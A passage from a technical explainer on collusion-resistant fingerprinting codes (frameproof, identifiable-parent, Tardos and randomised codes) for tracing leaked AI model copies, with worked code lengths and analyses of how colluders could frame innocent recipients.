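Suppose the word is 111. The holder of 000 is innocent, because no pair that includes this recipient can write 111. Any two of the three remaining pairs overlap, as the definition requires, so whichever pair the developer picks contains at least one culprit. Two of the three suspects are guilty and one is innocent, but no recipient belongs to all three pairs, so the developer cannot tell from the word which one is innocent.

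Panoui reports that van Trung and colleagues used graph theory to prove that, in any 2-secure frameproof code, a word made by a coalition of two and belonging to no recipient either identifies at least one culprit or narrows the search to three recipients, two of whom are guilty. In the graph, each recipient is a point, and a line joins any two who could have produced the word together. Any two lines must share a point. Either all the lines meet at one point, whose recipient must be guilty, or they form a triangle, with no fourth line because it would miss one of the sides.

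### The cost in marks

Concatenation, which replaces each symbol of an outer codeword with a short binary codeword, also works for secure frameproof codes. The inner code must then be secure frameproof itself, which rules out the identity code for four or more symbols. The outer code also needs a larger minimum distance. *Separation Properties and Related Bounds of Collusion-secure Fingerprinting Codes* (2013) gives a condition that, for two coalitions of at most c recipients, becomes

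D > N(1 − 1/c²),

where D is the minimum distance and N is the number of places. Boneh and Shaw's condition for frameproof codes has 1/c instead of 1/c², because it compares the coalition with only one outsider.

The four-word code can serve as the inner code for sixteen recipients. Each recipient gets a different line f(x) = a₀ + a₁x with coefficients from the field with four elements. The outer codeword lists the four values of f followed by the slope a₁. Two different lines agree in at most one of the five places, since parallel lines share only their slope and other lines meet once. Two disjoint pairs of recipients allow four comparisons between a member of one pair and a member of the other, so the pairs share symbols in at most four places. In at least one place they have no symbol in common, and there the inner code supplies a separating mark. The full code has 5 × 3 = 15 marks.

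Repeating the same step with this 15-mark code as the inner code produces a code for 1,048,576 recipients. The outer code uses the polynomials of degree at most 4 from the earlier 240-mark example, but it lists their values at all 16 elements of the field and adds the coefficient a₄ as a seventeenth symbol. Two different polynomials agree in at most four of these 17 symbols, so four comparisons account for at most 16 of them. The result is a 2-secure frameproof code with 17 × 15 = 255 marks, compared with 121 for the 2-frameproof code for the same number of recipients.

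Some of this increase may be avoidable. Panoui cites a bound by Stinson and Zaverucha, under which a c-secure frameproof code with n marks and q symbols serves at most

(2c² − 3c + 2) · q^⌈n/(2c − 1)⌉ − 2c² + 3c − 1

recipients. For 1,048,576 recipients and coalitions of two, this requires at least 55 binary marks, whereas the corresponding limit for frameproof codes is 39.

### The majority word

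Boneh and Shaw proved that every binary code with at least three recipients allows a three-way tie, however many marks it has. For any three codewords, the majority word has at each mark the bit that at least two of them have. For 011, 101 and 110, the majority word is 111.

Any two of the three recipients can write this word. Where their copies agree, their shared bit is already the majority bit, so they leave it unchanged. Where their copies differ, they can write either bit. Any of the three pairs could therefore be guilty, and whoever the developer names, at least one of those pairs doesn't include that person. So no binary code for three or more recipients can always identify a culprit when two recipients may collude.

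Choosing among the suspects at random can still lead to a false accusation. A developer who always names one of the three must name at least one of them with probability 1/3 or more. If the other two are the culprits, that recipient is innocent but has at least a 1/3 chance of being accused.

Two colluders who know a third recipient's codeword can cause such a tie deliberately. They write the victim's bit at every mark they can detect, and the result is the majority word of the three copies. The word still differs from the victim's codeword, so the frameproof guarantee holds, but the victim is now as much under suspicion as the culprits. Publishing the codebook, which is harmless if the developer acts only on exact matches, makes this attack easy.

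If the colluders' copies differ at many marks, filling those detectable marks at random is very unlikely to cause a tie. In the 255-mark code, any two copies differ at 104 or more marks, and the colluders would have to match some other recipient's bit at every one of them. A developer who accepts a small chance of error and keeps the codewords secret can therefore do better than the impossibility proof suggests.

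Three colluders can take a majority vote among their own copies at each mark, without knowing anyone else's codeword. Any two of them could have written the result, so each can truthfully point out that the other two could have done it alone. *Binary fingerprinting codes* (Fernández, Egorova and Kabatiansky, 2015) uses the majority vote to explain why even a randomly chosen family of binary codes cannot provide this kind of proof against coalitions of more than two. It suggests looking for a "net" of suspicious users that is as small as possible. This protects an innocent recipient much less, because the developer cannot tell a third colluder from a victim whose bits the other two copied.

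### Four levels of protection

Secure frameproof codes belong to a hierarchy that Staddon, Stinson and Wei helped work out in *Combinatorial Properties of Frameproof and Traceability Codes* (2000). The table starts with the strongest property. Each entry assumes that at most c recipients colluded and that they can write only symbols found in their own copies. An "explanation" is a coalition of at most c recipients that could have written the word.

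| Type of code | What the developer can rely on | What this means for an innocent recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The codeword closest to the extracted word belongs to a culprit | Their codeword is never the closest match |
| Identifiable-parent | At least one recipient belongs to every explanation | The developer can always name a proven culprit and has no need to guess |
| Secure frameproof | Every explanation includes a culprit | They may share an explanation with a culprit, but innocent people alone never fit |
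| Frameproof | An exact match belongs to a culprit | Their codeword is never an exact match |

In identifiable-parent codes, the "parents" are the codewords from which the colluders assembled the extracted word. A recipient who belongs to every coalition that could have produced that word must be guilty, because the real coalition is one of them.

Each property in the table implies the one below it. A traceability code is also an identifiable-parent code because every explanation must contain the recipient with the closest codeword. In an identifiable-parent code, all explanations share a member, so no two can be disjoint. Earlier work omitted the proof of this second step, which Panoui supplied.

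None of these implications holds in reverse. The identity code for four recipients is frameproof but not secure frameproof, because two pairs with no member in common can each produce 0000. The code 000, 011, 101, 110 is secure frameproof but lacks the identifiable-parent property, because any two of its last three words can produce 111. An example that separates the two strongest properties needs a larger alphabet. No binary code with three or more recipients has either property, because any two of three codewords can produce the word formed by taking the majority value in each position.

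Traceability codes also require less searching, because the developer compares the extracted word with each codeword only once. For 1,048,576 recipients, that takes about a million comparisons, whereas checking every possible pair would take about 550 billion.

### Larger alphabets

With three or more symbols, three codewords can all differ at the same mark, so there may be no majority symbol to write. Panoui gives the example 000, 011, 102 and 220, where the developer can always name a culprit if there are at most two colluders and they can write only symbols they hold. At each mark, the symbols 1 and 2 each appear in only one codeword, so any 1 or 2 in the extracted word identifies a culprit. The only word without a 1 or a 2 is 000, and no pair can write it unless one of them holds it, so its holder must be guilty.

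This code is not a traceability code. Recipients 011 and 102 can together write 001, in which the final 1 identifies the holder of 011. But 001 differs from both 011 and 000 at only one mark, so a developer who looks for the closest codeword finds a tie between a culprit and an innocent recipient.

An identifiable-parent code needs more symbols than the coalition has members, a result that Panoui credits to Staddon and colleagues. If the coalition has c members and there are at most c symbols, then at each mark at least two of any c + 1 codewords share a symbol. Any c of those c + 1 recipients could have produced the word made up of these shared symbols, because when one recipient is left out, another still has the needed symbol at each mark. No recipient therefore belongs to every coalition that could have produced the word. The majority word is the case of two symbols and three codewords.

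If the alphabet is large enough, a culprit can be named with certainty even among a large number of recipients. The outer code of the 255-mark example, used on its own, has 17 marks, each taking one of 16 symbols, and serves 1,048,576 recipients. When two colluders assemble a word from their own symbols, at least one supplies nine or more of the 17. An innocent recipient's codeword matches each colluder's in at most four places, so it matches the assembled word in at most eight. The closest codeword therefore always belongs to a culprit. The binary version loses this certainty because colluders can mix bits within a block, which lets them write symbols that neither holds.

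The same thing happens with a large alphabet if colluders can write any symbol at a detectable mark. In the small example, 011 and 102 differ at all three marks, so their holders could write any of the 27 possible words and frame either of the other two recipients exactly. The 17-mark code has the same weakness as the earlier 15-mark outer code, where two recipients with constant polynomials could frame others. So a code at the top of the hierarchy may not even be frameproof when colluders can write any symbol at these marks.

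Better codewords could prevent exact framing, but they could not make it possible to name a culprit with certainty. Panoui extends Boneh and Shaw's proof to alphabets of any size, for colluders who can write any symbol or leave a mark unreadable. The proof takes three codewords and builds a new word from the majority symbol wherever there is one. Where all three differ, every pair can detect the mark and can therefore write the same arbitrary symbol or a blank there. All three pairs can again produce the same word. In the small example, any two of the recipients 000, 011 and 102 can write 00?, with the question mark standing for a blank.

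Billet and Phan therefore describe identifiable-parent codes as secure only in a restricted attack model. The restriction is realistic for encrypted broadcasts, the setting for which Chor, Fiat and Naor invented traceability codes in 1994. The symbols in their system are cryptographic keys. Each subscriber's smartcard holds one key for every position, and a decoder needs a working key at every position to recover the broadcast. Colluders can copy one another's keys, but a made-up key will not decrypt anything, and a blank position makes the decoder useless.

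Hidden bits in a model's weights cannot give the developer such certainty, because a binary alphabet is too small even for coalitions of two. Class labels offer a large enough alphabet, but colluders are not limited to their own symbols, as they are by the smartcard's encryption. They can merge their copies into a classifier that gives a label none of the copies would give and still works well enough to be worth leaking.

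## Secret random codes that limit the chance of accusing an innocent recipient

A developer who cannot identify a culprit with certainty can still make false accusations very rare by drawing the codewords at random and keeping them secret. Colluders must then choose the leaked model's codeword without knowing whom it will implicate.

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe such a code by two error probabilities. The first, ε, limits the chance that the developer accuses anyone outside the coalition, and the second limits the chance that the developer accuses none of the colluders. Both limits apply to every coalition of the permitted size and to every strategy, because the chance comes from the developer's random choices. Blayer and Tassa argue that ε should be much smaller than the second probability, since colluders tend to leak again. If the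 developer accuses no colluder in three leaks out of four, a coalition that keeps leaking will still have a member accused after four leaks on average.

### Boneh and Shaw's block code

Boneh and Shaw's basic code serves a small group of c + 1 recipients, of whom up to c may collude. Peikert, shelat and Smith describe it in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* as c blocks of d marks each. Recipient 1 has 1s in every block, recipient 2 has 0s in the first block and 1s in the rest, and each later recipient has one more block of 0s, so the last recipient has only 0s.

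| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Recipient 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Recipient 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| Recipient 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

Before embedding the codewords, the developer shuffles the marks into a secret order that is the same for every copy. Colluders can see where their copies differ, but not which block a mark comes from.

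Recipient 2 is the only one whose symbols differ between blocks 1 and 2. If recipient 2 is innocent, the colluders cannot tell the two blocks apart, so they write roughly equal numbers of 1s in each. A clear imbalance is therefore evidence against recipient 2. Blocks 2 and 3 test recipient 3 in the same way. Only recipient 1 has 1s in block 1, so a single 1 there proves that recipient 1 took part. Likewise, a single 0 in the last block proves that recipient 4 took part.

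The developer has to allow for imbalances that arise by chance. Suppose two neighbouring blocks contain k 1s in total. If the recipient between them is innocent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a random count strays from its average, limits the chance that the earlier block has fewer than k/2 − a of them to e^(−2a²/k). Write L for ln(2c/ε). The developer accuses the recipient if the number of 1s in the earlier block is below

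k/2 − √(kL/2),

which keeps the chance of error at or below ε/(2c) for each recipient.

This test also limits how fast the number of 1s can rise from block to block without an accusation. Block 1 must contain none, block 2 can contain at most 2L, block 3 at most 6L, and block s at most s(s − 1)L. The last block must contain only 1s, or the developer accuses the last recipient. If the blocks are longer than c(c − 1)L, the colluders cannot meet all these conditions, so the developer always accuses somebody. Boneh and Shaw proved their code secure for blocks of length d = 2c²L, which makes 2c³L marks in total.

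For four recipients and an ε of one in a million, L is about 15.6, so each block has 281 marks and the code has 843. Suppose recipients 2 and 4 collude and write random bits wherever their copies differ. Their copies match in block 1, so it stays all zeros, while blocks 2 and 3 each end up with about 140 ones. The last block is not all ones, so recipient 4 is guilty. Blocks 1 and 2 together contain about 140 ones, and the test requires at least 37 of them to be in block 1. Block 1 has none, so the developer accuses recipient 2. Blocks 2 and 3 have about the same number of ones, so the developer does not accuse recipient 3.

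Protecting innocent recipients depends on keeping the order of the marks secret. The copies of recipients 1 and 4 differ at every mark, so together these two can write any word. If they knew the order, they could write recipient 2's codeword.

The code's length grows with the cube of the coalition size c, and the code covers only c + 1 recipients. To cover more, Boneh and Shaw used it as the inner code of a concatenated code whose length grows like c⁴ log(1/ε) log(M/ε), where M is the number of recipients. Peikert and colleagues prove that the block code cannot be much shorter, because in shorter blocks colluders can make the number of 1s rise so smoothly that no step stands out. They also prove that any secure code needs at least about c² log(1/(cε)) marks when ε is small enough.

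### Tardos's code

Gábor Tardos's *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* gives a code with length of order c² log(M/ε), where c is the coalition size, M is the number of recipients, and ε is the error probability. This is roughly the square root of the length Boneh and Shaw needed for the same task.

The simplest random code chooses every bit with a fair coin, but three colluders can defeat it. At each detectable mark, where their copies differ, they write the symbol that only one of them holds. Their copies all agree at about a quarter of the marks, and there every colluder matches the leaked copy. At the other three quarters, only one colluder matches it, so each colluder matches at a third of those marks on average, which is another quarter of the total. Each colluder therefore matches the leaked copy at 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of the marks on average, as an innocent recipient does.

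Tardos gave each mark its own secret bias p, the probability that a recipient has a 1 there. To choose a bias, the developer draws an angle r at random between 0° and 90° and sets p = sin² r. The resulting arcsine distribution favours extreme values, so about a fifth of the biases are below 0.1 and another fifth are above 0.9. A cutoff keeps every bias between 1/(300c) and 1 − 1/(300c). The developer then draws each recipient's symbols independently, using the same biases for everyone, so new recipients can join at any time.

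After a leak, the developer computes a score for each recipient by adding one term per mark. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) gives the symmetric form of this score, which *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) credits to Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik.

| Symbol in the extracted word | Recipient's symbol | Term added to the score |
|---|---|---|
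| 1 | 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) |
| 1 | 0 | −√(p/(1 − p)) |
| 0 | 0 | +√(p/(1 − p)) |
| 0 | 1 | −√((1 − p)/p) |

A rare symbol in common with the leaked copy counts for the most. At a mark with p = 0.01, a recipient who shares a 1 with the leaked copy gains 9.95 points, while one who has a 0 there loses only 0.10. For an innocent recipient the gains and losses cancel on average, because

p · √((1 − p)/p) − (1 − p) · √(p/(1 − p)) = 0,

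and each term has a variance of 1. The symmetric score ranks recipients in the same order as a weighted count of matches, in which a mark with bias p has weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). It is therefore a refined version of the share of matching bits.

Tardos's original score uses only the marks where the extracted word has a 1, which correspond to the first two rows of the table. Let k be ln(1/ε) rounded up, where ε is now the permitted chance of accusing one particular innocent recipient. Tardos used 100c²k marks and accused everyone whose score exceeded 20ck.

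For coalitions of three and an ε of one in a million, k is 14. The code has 100 · 9 · 14 = 12,600 marks, and the threshold is 20 · 3 · 14 = 840. An innocent recipient's score averages 0 with a standard deviation of at most 112, so the threshold is more than seven standard deviations above the average. The scores of three colluders average about 1,390 each.

A chance of one in a million per person is too high for a million recipients, since it allows about one false accusation on average. To keep the chance of accusing any innocent recipient below one in a thousand, the developer needs an ε of about one in a billion. That raises k to 21 and the length to 18,900 marks. The frameproof code for a million recipients and coalitions of three had 208 marks, but it protected innocent recipients only against exact matches and could leave the developer with no one to accuse.

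Later analyses shortened the code. Tardos's proof that the developer catches a colluder covers coalitions of seven or more, and he remarked that it could extend to four, which still excludes the example's coalition of three. Blayer and Tassa chose constants that work for every c of at least 2 and need 85c²k marks, or 10,710 in the example. Their savings grow to a factor of up to about four if the developer accepts a higher chance of missing the colluders. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* also treats the two errors separately and reduces the length to about 4π²c² ln(1/ε), or 39.5c² ln(1/ε), for large coalitions. Under similar conditions, fewer than 46c² ln(1/ε) marks are enough once c exceeds 9.

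Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues replaced the continuous range of biases with a small set of values, which takes less memory to store. Their codes are also about a fifth as long as Tardos's when coalitions are large. According to *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), Amiri and Tardos came close to the theoretical limit for large c, about 1.4c² ln(M/ε), with a method that requires heavy computation. Amiri combined Tardos's secret biases with an older accusation algorithm and conjectured that the resulting rate is the best possible.

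Even shorter codes worked in simulations. Blayer and Tassa tested 100 recipients, coalitions of 5 to 20 and four strategies, and in most cases a constant below 8 was enough, compared with Tardos's 100. For coalitions of 20 and error rates of 1%, the shortest code they could prove secure had a constant of about 38, while 6.4 was enough in the simulation. But they tested no false-accusation rate below 1 in 200, and four strategies don't cover everything a coalition might try. A developer who relies on these shorter codes has simulation results but no proven bound on false accusations.

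### Protecting the innocent and catching colluders

Tardos's code comes with two separate guarantees, and they depend on different assumptions. The false-accusation bound requires only that the extracted word be independent of the innocent recipient's codeword once the biases are fixed. The proof, as Blayer and Tassa retrace it, treats the biases and the extracted word as given. The innocent recipient's symbols are still random, so the score is a sum of independent terms with average 0 and variance at most 1. For a suitably small number α, the chance that such a sum over n marks exceeds a threshold z is at most

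e^(α²n − αz).

With α = 1/(10c), Tardos's code length gives α²n = k and his threshold gives αz = 2k, so the bound is e^(−k), which is at most ε. The same calculation works for the symmetric score.

The bound in this proof holds whatever the colluders write, even if they change undetectable marks, add noise or merge their copies in a way that scrambles every mark. It also holds for a coalition of any size. Nuida and colleagues likewise note that their code is unlikely to accuse an innocent recipient even when the coalition is larger than the developer planned for. But a developer who accuses the top scorer regardless of the threshold loses the guarantee, because someone always has the highest score, even if the extracted word is pure noise.

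Catching a colluder is harder to guarantee. The proof adds up the colluders' scores and shows that the total is too large for every colluder to stay below the threshold. With the symmetric score and no cutoff on the biases, this total averages 2/π, or about 0.637, per mark. Because the biases follow the arcsine distribution, the average does not depend on the colluders' strategy. Marks where their copies differ add nothing on average, whichever symbol they choose, so the whole average comes from marks where all their copies agree and the marking assumption forces them to keep the shared symbol.

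The colluders can escape without that assumption or some weaker limit on how many undetectable marks they can change. For example, if they could set every mark to 0, all scores under Tardos's original rule would be zero and the developer would accuse nobody. A coalition that is too large can also escape, because its members share a fixed total score. In the 12,600-mark code, five colluders who share it evenly average just under 840 points each and will often all stay below the threshold. In both cases the leak remains unsolved, but innocent recipients are no more likely to be accused.

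For models, this is a considerable advantage over frameproof codes. Tardos's bound on false accusations holds however much the marks are damaged, as long as the damage is unrelated to the innocent recipient's codeword. A frameproof code may fail to protect that recipient after a change to a single undetectable mark.

### When the codebook leaks

The independence that protects innocent recipients disappears if the coalition learns their codewords. Two colluders can then combine their own copies with a victim's codeword by writing, at each mark, the value that most of the three share. All three people then have the same expected score, about 0.212 per mark under the symmetric rule without a cutoff.

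Three colluders can make the victim look guiltier than themselves. They copy the victim's symbol at every mark they can detect, and keep their shared symbol everywhere else. The expected scores follow directly from the table of terms. If the extracted word matched the victim at every mark, the victim would gain 2√(p(1 − p)) on average at a mark with bias p. The colluders fail to match the victim only where all three of them hold the opposite symbol. This multiplies the victim's average by

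1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p),

so the victim scores 6(p(1 − p))^(3/2). Adding up the sixteen possible combinations of symbols for the victim and the three colluders gives 2(p(1 − p))^(3/2) for each colluder. The victim therefore scores three times as much as any colluder at every bias. Under the arcsine distribution without a cutoff, (p(1 − p))^(3/2) averages 1/(6π). This gives 1/π, or about 0.318, per mark for the victim and 1/(3π), or about 0.106, for each colluder. These figures are a fresh calculation from the score's definition and do not come from a published experiment.

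Tardos's original score gives an even worse result. The averages are half as large. In the 12,600-mark code, with the cutoff included, the victim scores about 2,090 points and each colluder about 700. The threshold is 840, so the developer will usually accuse only the victim.

Leaking only the biases does less harm. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* calls the list of biases the code's secret key, known only to the provider. Colluders who obtain it can choose symbols that lower their own scores, so they may escape accusation. Knowing the biases doesn't make it easier to frame an innocent recipient, because the bound on false accusations already treats the biases as fixed and innocent recipients' symbols remain random.

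A developer can publish a frameproof codebook, but must keep a Tardos codebook secret for as long as any marked copy may leak. This secrecy makes accusations harder to prove in public. If the developer discloses codewords to support one accusation, later colluders can use them to frame the recipients to whom they were assigned.

### Randomised frameproof codes

Some random codes protect innocent recipients even after the codebook becomes public. *Randomized Frameproof Codes* (Anthapadmanabhan and Barg, 2008) considers software that checks its own marks every time it runs, and works only if they form a codeword that the distributor has issued. The distributor accuses the person whose codeword is in the leaked copy. A copy with an unassigned word would not run, so colluders can leak a working copy without being accused only by writing another recipient's codeword, which frames that recipient.

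A secret random key selects the codebook, as in the codes of Barg and colleagues. The resulting code is c-frameproof with error ε when, for every coalition X of at most c recipients,

Pr[ F(X) contains the codeword of a recipient outside X ] ≤ ε.

The probability refers to the choice of key, and F(X) is again the set of words that the coalition can write.

Anthapadmanabhan and Barg point out that if colluders only had to fail most of the time, the requirement would be trivial to meet at almost any rate, since colluders who don't know the codebook are unlikely to hit a valid word by luck. Their definition requires that, with high probability, the coalition can't produce any innocent recipient's codeword even if it knows the codebook. A coalition formed without regard to the codebook therefore gains nothing from seeing it later. The definition doesn't protect against people who read the codebook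 before choosing their partners, because they can look for one of the rare coalitions that can frame somebody.

A code that traces colluders reliably need not be frameproof in this sense. In Boneh and Shaw's block code, for example, the first and last recipients can together write every possible word, including everyone else's codeword, whatever the secret order. The other recipients are protected only because these two don't know the order.

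Anthapadmanabhan and Barg's basic construction draws every bit independently, with the same bias p at every mark. In a code with n marks, a coalition of c recipients has about np^c marks where all members hold a 1 and about n(1 − p)^c where all hold a 0. They can frame an outsider only if the outsider agrees with them at all of these marks. Multiplying the chance of this by the number of recipients shows that the error shrinks exponentially with length for every rate below

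−p^c log₂ p − (1 − p)^c log₂(1 − p).

The next table compares the best rates from this formula, in bits of identity per mark, with the rates they quote for error-free frameproof codes and for codes that trace colluders.

| Type of code | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised frameproof | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1392 | 0.1066 |
| Frameproof without error | 0.2075 | 0.0693 | 0.04 | 0.026 |
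| Tracing with small error | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0158 | 0.0006 |

The gain over error-free codes is roughly a factor of c, but it applies to very long codes. With fair coins, each mark separates a given outsider from three colluders with probability 1/8, so the chance that none of n marks does is (7/8)^n. Keeping the sum of these chances over 1,048,576 recipients below one in a million takes 208 marks, rather than the 80 that a rate of 0.25 would suggest. The Reed–Solomon combination also needs 208 marks, but has no chance of error. For coalitions of ten, the random code needs 776 marks, compared with 992 for the Reed–Solomon combination.

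The software must also check words quickly. If the issued codewords follow no pattern, a check may require searching the whole codebook, which at a fixed rate grows exponentially with n. For coalitions of two, Anthapadmanabhan and Barg use a random linear code, which reaches the same rate of 0.5. The sum of any two of its codewords is another codeword, and a few simple equations identify valid words. Binary linear codes fail against three colluders, who can add their codewords mark by mark. The sum has their shared symbol wherever all three agree, so they can write the resulting word, and it is valid because sums of codewords are also codewords.

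For larger coalitions, Anthapadmanabhan and Barg combine the random code with a Reed–Solomon outer code. This makes the check fast but divides the rate by the coalition size c. Against three colluders, the rate falls to about 0.083, slightly above the 0.069 of error-free codes.

A recipient who holds a model's weights can run them with any software, so the developer cannot enforce such a check. Without it, colluders who obey the marking assumption can avoid identification by producing a word assigned to no one, as with other frameproof codes. The code still limits the chance of framing an innocent recipient if the developer acts only on exact matches.

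## Damaged marks: how accepting near matches makes framing easier

Whoever leaks a model may first fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or compress it by storing its weights less precisely, and either step can flip some of its marks. A developer who requires an exact match would then name nobody, even if one recipient acted alone. Developers therefore also accept words that are close to a codeword, for example those that match it at T or more marks.

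Accepting near matches makes framing easier, because a coalition no longer has to produce an innocent recipient's whole codeword. The identity code, where each recipient has one private mark, resists coalitions of every size if the developer requires an exact match. Suppose the developer allows for one damaged mark. Any two recipients can then set their private marks to 0 and leak a copy that contains only 0s. Every codeword has a single 1, so the leaked copy differs from each codeword at only one mark, and the developer would accuse every recipient.

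### A threshold that colluders cannot reach

Colluders can copy an outsider's symbol everywhere except at the separating marks, where all of them hold the opposite bit. They cannot change those marks deliberately, but fine-tuning or compression may flip some of them to the outsider's bit by luck. Let s be the largest number of such lucky flips the developer wants to allow for, and let e be the number of damaged marks a lone leaker's copy may have and still be accepted. The outsider is safe if every coalition of at most c recipients leaves at least

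e + s + 1

separating marks. An ordinary frameproof code guarantees only one, which is enough only if e and s are both zero.

Codes with few agreements between codewords can guarantee more. Suppose any two codewords agree in at most a of N places. Each colluder then supplies at most a of the outsider's symbols, so c colluders supply at most c·a, and luck adds at most s. The threshold must therefore satisfy

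T > c·a + s.

A lone leaker's copy still passes if at most N − T places are damaged.

The 240-mark code for a million recipients uses polynomials with five coefficients. It has 15 places, each stored as a block of sixteen bits with a single 1. Using fewer coefficients reduces both the number of recipients and the number of places where two codewords can agree. The options for coalitions of three with s = 0 are as follows.

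| Coefficients | Recipients | Places three colluders can match | Lowest safe threshold | Damaged places tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 256 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The table counts whole blocks, and a block matches only if all sixteen of its bits match. Counting single bits can make weak evidence look strong. In the code for 4,096 recipients, any two codewords agree in at least 210 of the 240 bits, because each codeword contains only fifteen 1s. Three colluders can match a victim in six blocks and set the other nine to all 0s, leaving one wrong bit in each of those nine. Their word matches 231 of the victim's 240 bits, or 96%.

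Allowing for lucky flips is worthwhile even when damage is light. Suppose fine-tuning flips each bit with probability 2%. With a threshold of 7 blocks, the developer names a lone leaker about 99% of the time. But three well-placed colluders who know the codebook have about a 2% chance of framing their victim, because one of the nine blocks they set to 0s may gain the victim's 1 by accident. Raising the threshold to 8 cuts that chance to about 0.1%, and the developer still names a lone leaker 97% of the time.

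A developer who needs both a million recipients and a high tolerance for damage can use a larger alphabet. With 32 symbols, four coefficients are enough for 1,048,576 recipients, and two codewords agree in at most three places. Three colluders can match nine places, so a threshold of 10 is safe when s = 0. The code has 32 places, so it tolerates 22 damaged ones, but it needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 marks instead of 240.

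### Random codewords of 48 bits

Random codewords come with no such limit on agreements. Suppose each recipient gets 48 random bits and the developer accepts 41 or more matches, a setting used in tests of marked image generators. An unrelated word matches an innocent recipient's bit with probability 1/2 at each mark. The developer accepts up to seven mismatches, so the chance of a false match is

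[C(48,0) + C(48,1) + … + C(48,7)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656,

or about 3 in 10 million. Here C(48,j) is the number of ways to choose which j marks fail to match.

This small number does not apply to a coalition that knows the codebook and controls every detectable mark. Such a coalition fails to match its victim only where all its members hold the opposite bit. For c colluders this happens at each mark with probability u = 1/2ᶜ, so the chance of reaching 41 matches is

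the sum of C(48,j) · uʲ · (1 − u)⁴⁸⁻ʲ for j from 0 to 7.

The next table gives the results, which are a fresh calculation from the binomial distribution and not measurements from an experiment.

| Coalition | Chance of a mismatch at each mark | Chance of an exact match | Chance of 41 or more matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/4 | 1 in a million | 6% |
| Three | 1/8 | 0.16% | 75% |
| Four | 1/16 | 4.5% | 99% |

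Each percentage is also the average share of innocent recipients whom such a coalition could frame. Among 100 recipients, a pair could frame any of about six on average. Accepting seven mismatches makes framing by a pair about 60,000 times as likely as under the exact matching that Anthapadmanabhan and Barg assume.

Longer random codewords help against pairs but not against trios. Three colluders can match 7/8 (87.5%) of a victim's bits on average, while the threshold of 41 out of 48 is only 85.4%. If the developer adds marks but keeps the same percentage threshold, the trio's share of matches approaches 87.5%, and framing becomes almost certain. A pair's share approaches 75%, so about 430 marks are enough to keep its chance of framing a given person below one in a million. For longer codewords to protect against c colluders, a developer who uses fair random bits must set the tolerated share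 of damaged marks below 1/2ᶜ.

Colluders who don't know the codebook are much less likely to frame an innocent recipient. What a pair writes is unrelated to an outsider's random bits, so the chance of framing that person goes back to 3 in 10 million. But if the two fill their detectable marks at random, each matches the word at only 36 marks on average and has about a 6% chance of reaching 41, so the developer will usually name nobody.

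Naming the holder of the closest codeword instead would catch such a pair more often. *Fingerprinting with Minimum Distance Decoding* (2007) analyses this rule for random codes. The two colluders' codewords differ at about half the marks, and the forged word must match at least one of them at half or more of those marks. It therefore differs from that codeword at no more than about a quarter of all marks, but from an innocent recipient's at about half. For long codes and two colluders, the rule works at any rate below 1 − H(0.25), or about 0.19 bits of identity per mark, where H is the binary entropy function.

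This protection also depends on keeping codewords secret. Two colluders who know a victim's codeword can combine it with their own two by taking the majority value at each position, and the victim's codeword may then be the closest match to the result.

Large alphabets make random codes safer, provided that colluders cannot invent symbols. Amiri describes an early accusation rule for encrypted broadcasts, where the symbols are cryptographic keys. Each place has 2c² possible keys, subscribers receive theirs at random, and the distributor accuses anyone who shares more than a fraction 1/c of the keys in a pirate decoder. Even if c colluders know their victim's keys, the chance that one of them holds the victim's key at any given place is at most c/(2c²) = 1/(2c), half the threshold. Three colluders could therefore match the victim at about one place in six, well below the threshold of one in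 three, a margin that two-valued marks do not provide.

### Weaker versions of the marking assumption

The codes discussed so far treat damage as an exception to the marking assumption, but researchers have also built limited damage into the assumption itself. Guth and Pfitzmann (1999), in *Error- and Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, observed that Boneh and Shaw had allowed only changes to the marks that colluders make by comparing copies. Most embedding methods cannot reliably prevent other changes.

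One remedy is to repeat each mark. If 5% of bits flip at random, about 12 of 240 marks will be wrong. If each mark is stored three times and read by majority vote, fewer than two will be wrong on average, but each recipient's copy must hold 720 bits. Guth and Pfitzmann considered repetition too inefficient and generalised Boneh and Shaw's codes so that the code itself tolerates errors.

Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues (2009), in *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes*, give an exact version, the δ-Marking Assumption. In a code with m marks, the extracted word may differ from the colluders' shared symbols at up to δm undetectable marks. When δ is zero, this is the original assumption. They also assume that the colluders know neither the innocent recipients' codewords nor the secret biases used to generate them.

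Their proof allows for the worst case, in which the damage falls on the marks with the greatest weight in the score and every altered mark favours an innocent recipient over the colluders. The largest weight grows with the coalition size, so damage adds more to the required code length when coalitions are larger. The table below gives code lengths for a billion recipients and a total error probability of one in a million. The last column is calculated from their formula.

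| Largest coalition c | Marks if none are damaged | Marks if some may be damaged | Damaged marks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 410 | 444 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,423 | 1,646 | 4 |
| 4 | 2,360 | 2,879 | 7 |
| 6 | 5,909 | 8,244 | 14 |
| 8 | 11,062 | 17,879 | 24 |

For coalitions of eight, a code that tolerates damage to about one mark in 730 is 62% longer. A developer who expects fine-tuning to flip several per cent of the marks needs a much more tolerant code.

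Nuida and colleagues always accuse the recipient with the highest score, which shortens the code. But if the damage exceeds the limit or the coalition is larger than planned, their theorem no longer bounds the chance that this recipient is innocent. Tardos's fixed threshold would still bound the chance of accusing an innocent recipient in both cases.

### Wrong bits and missing bits

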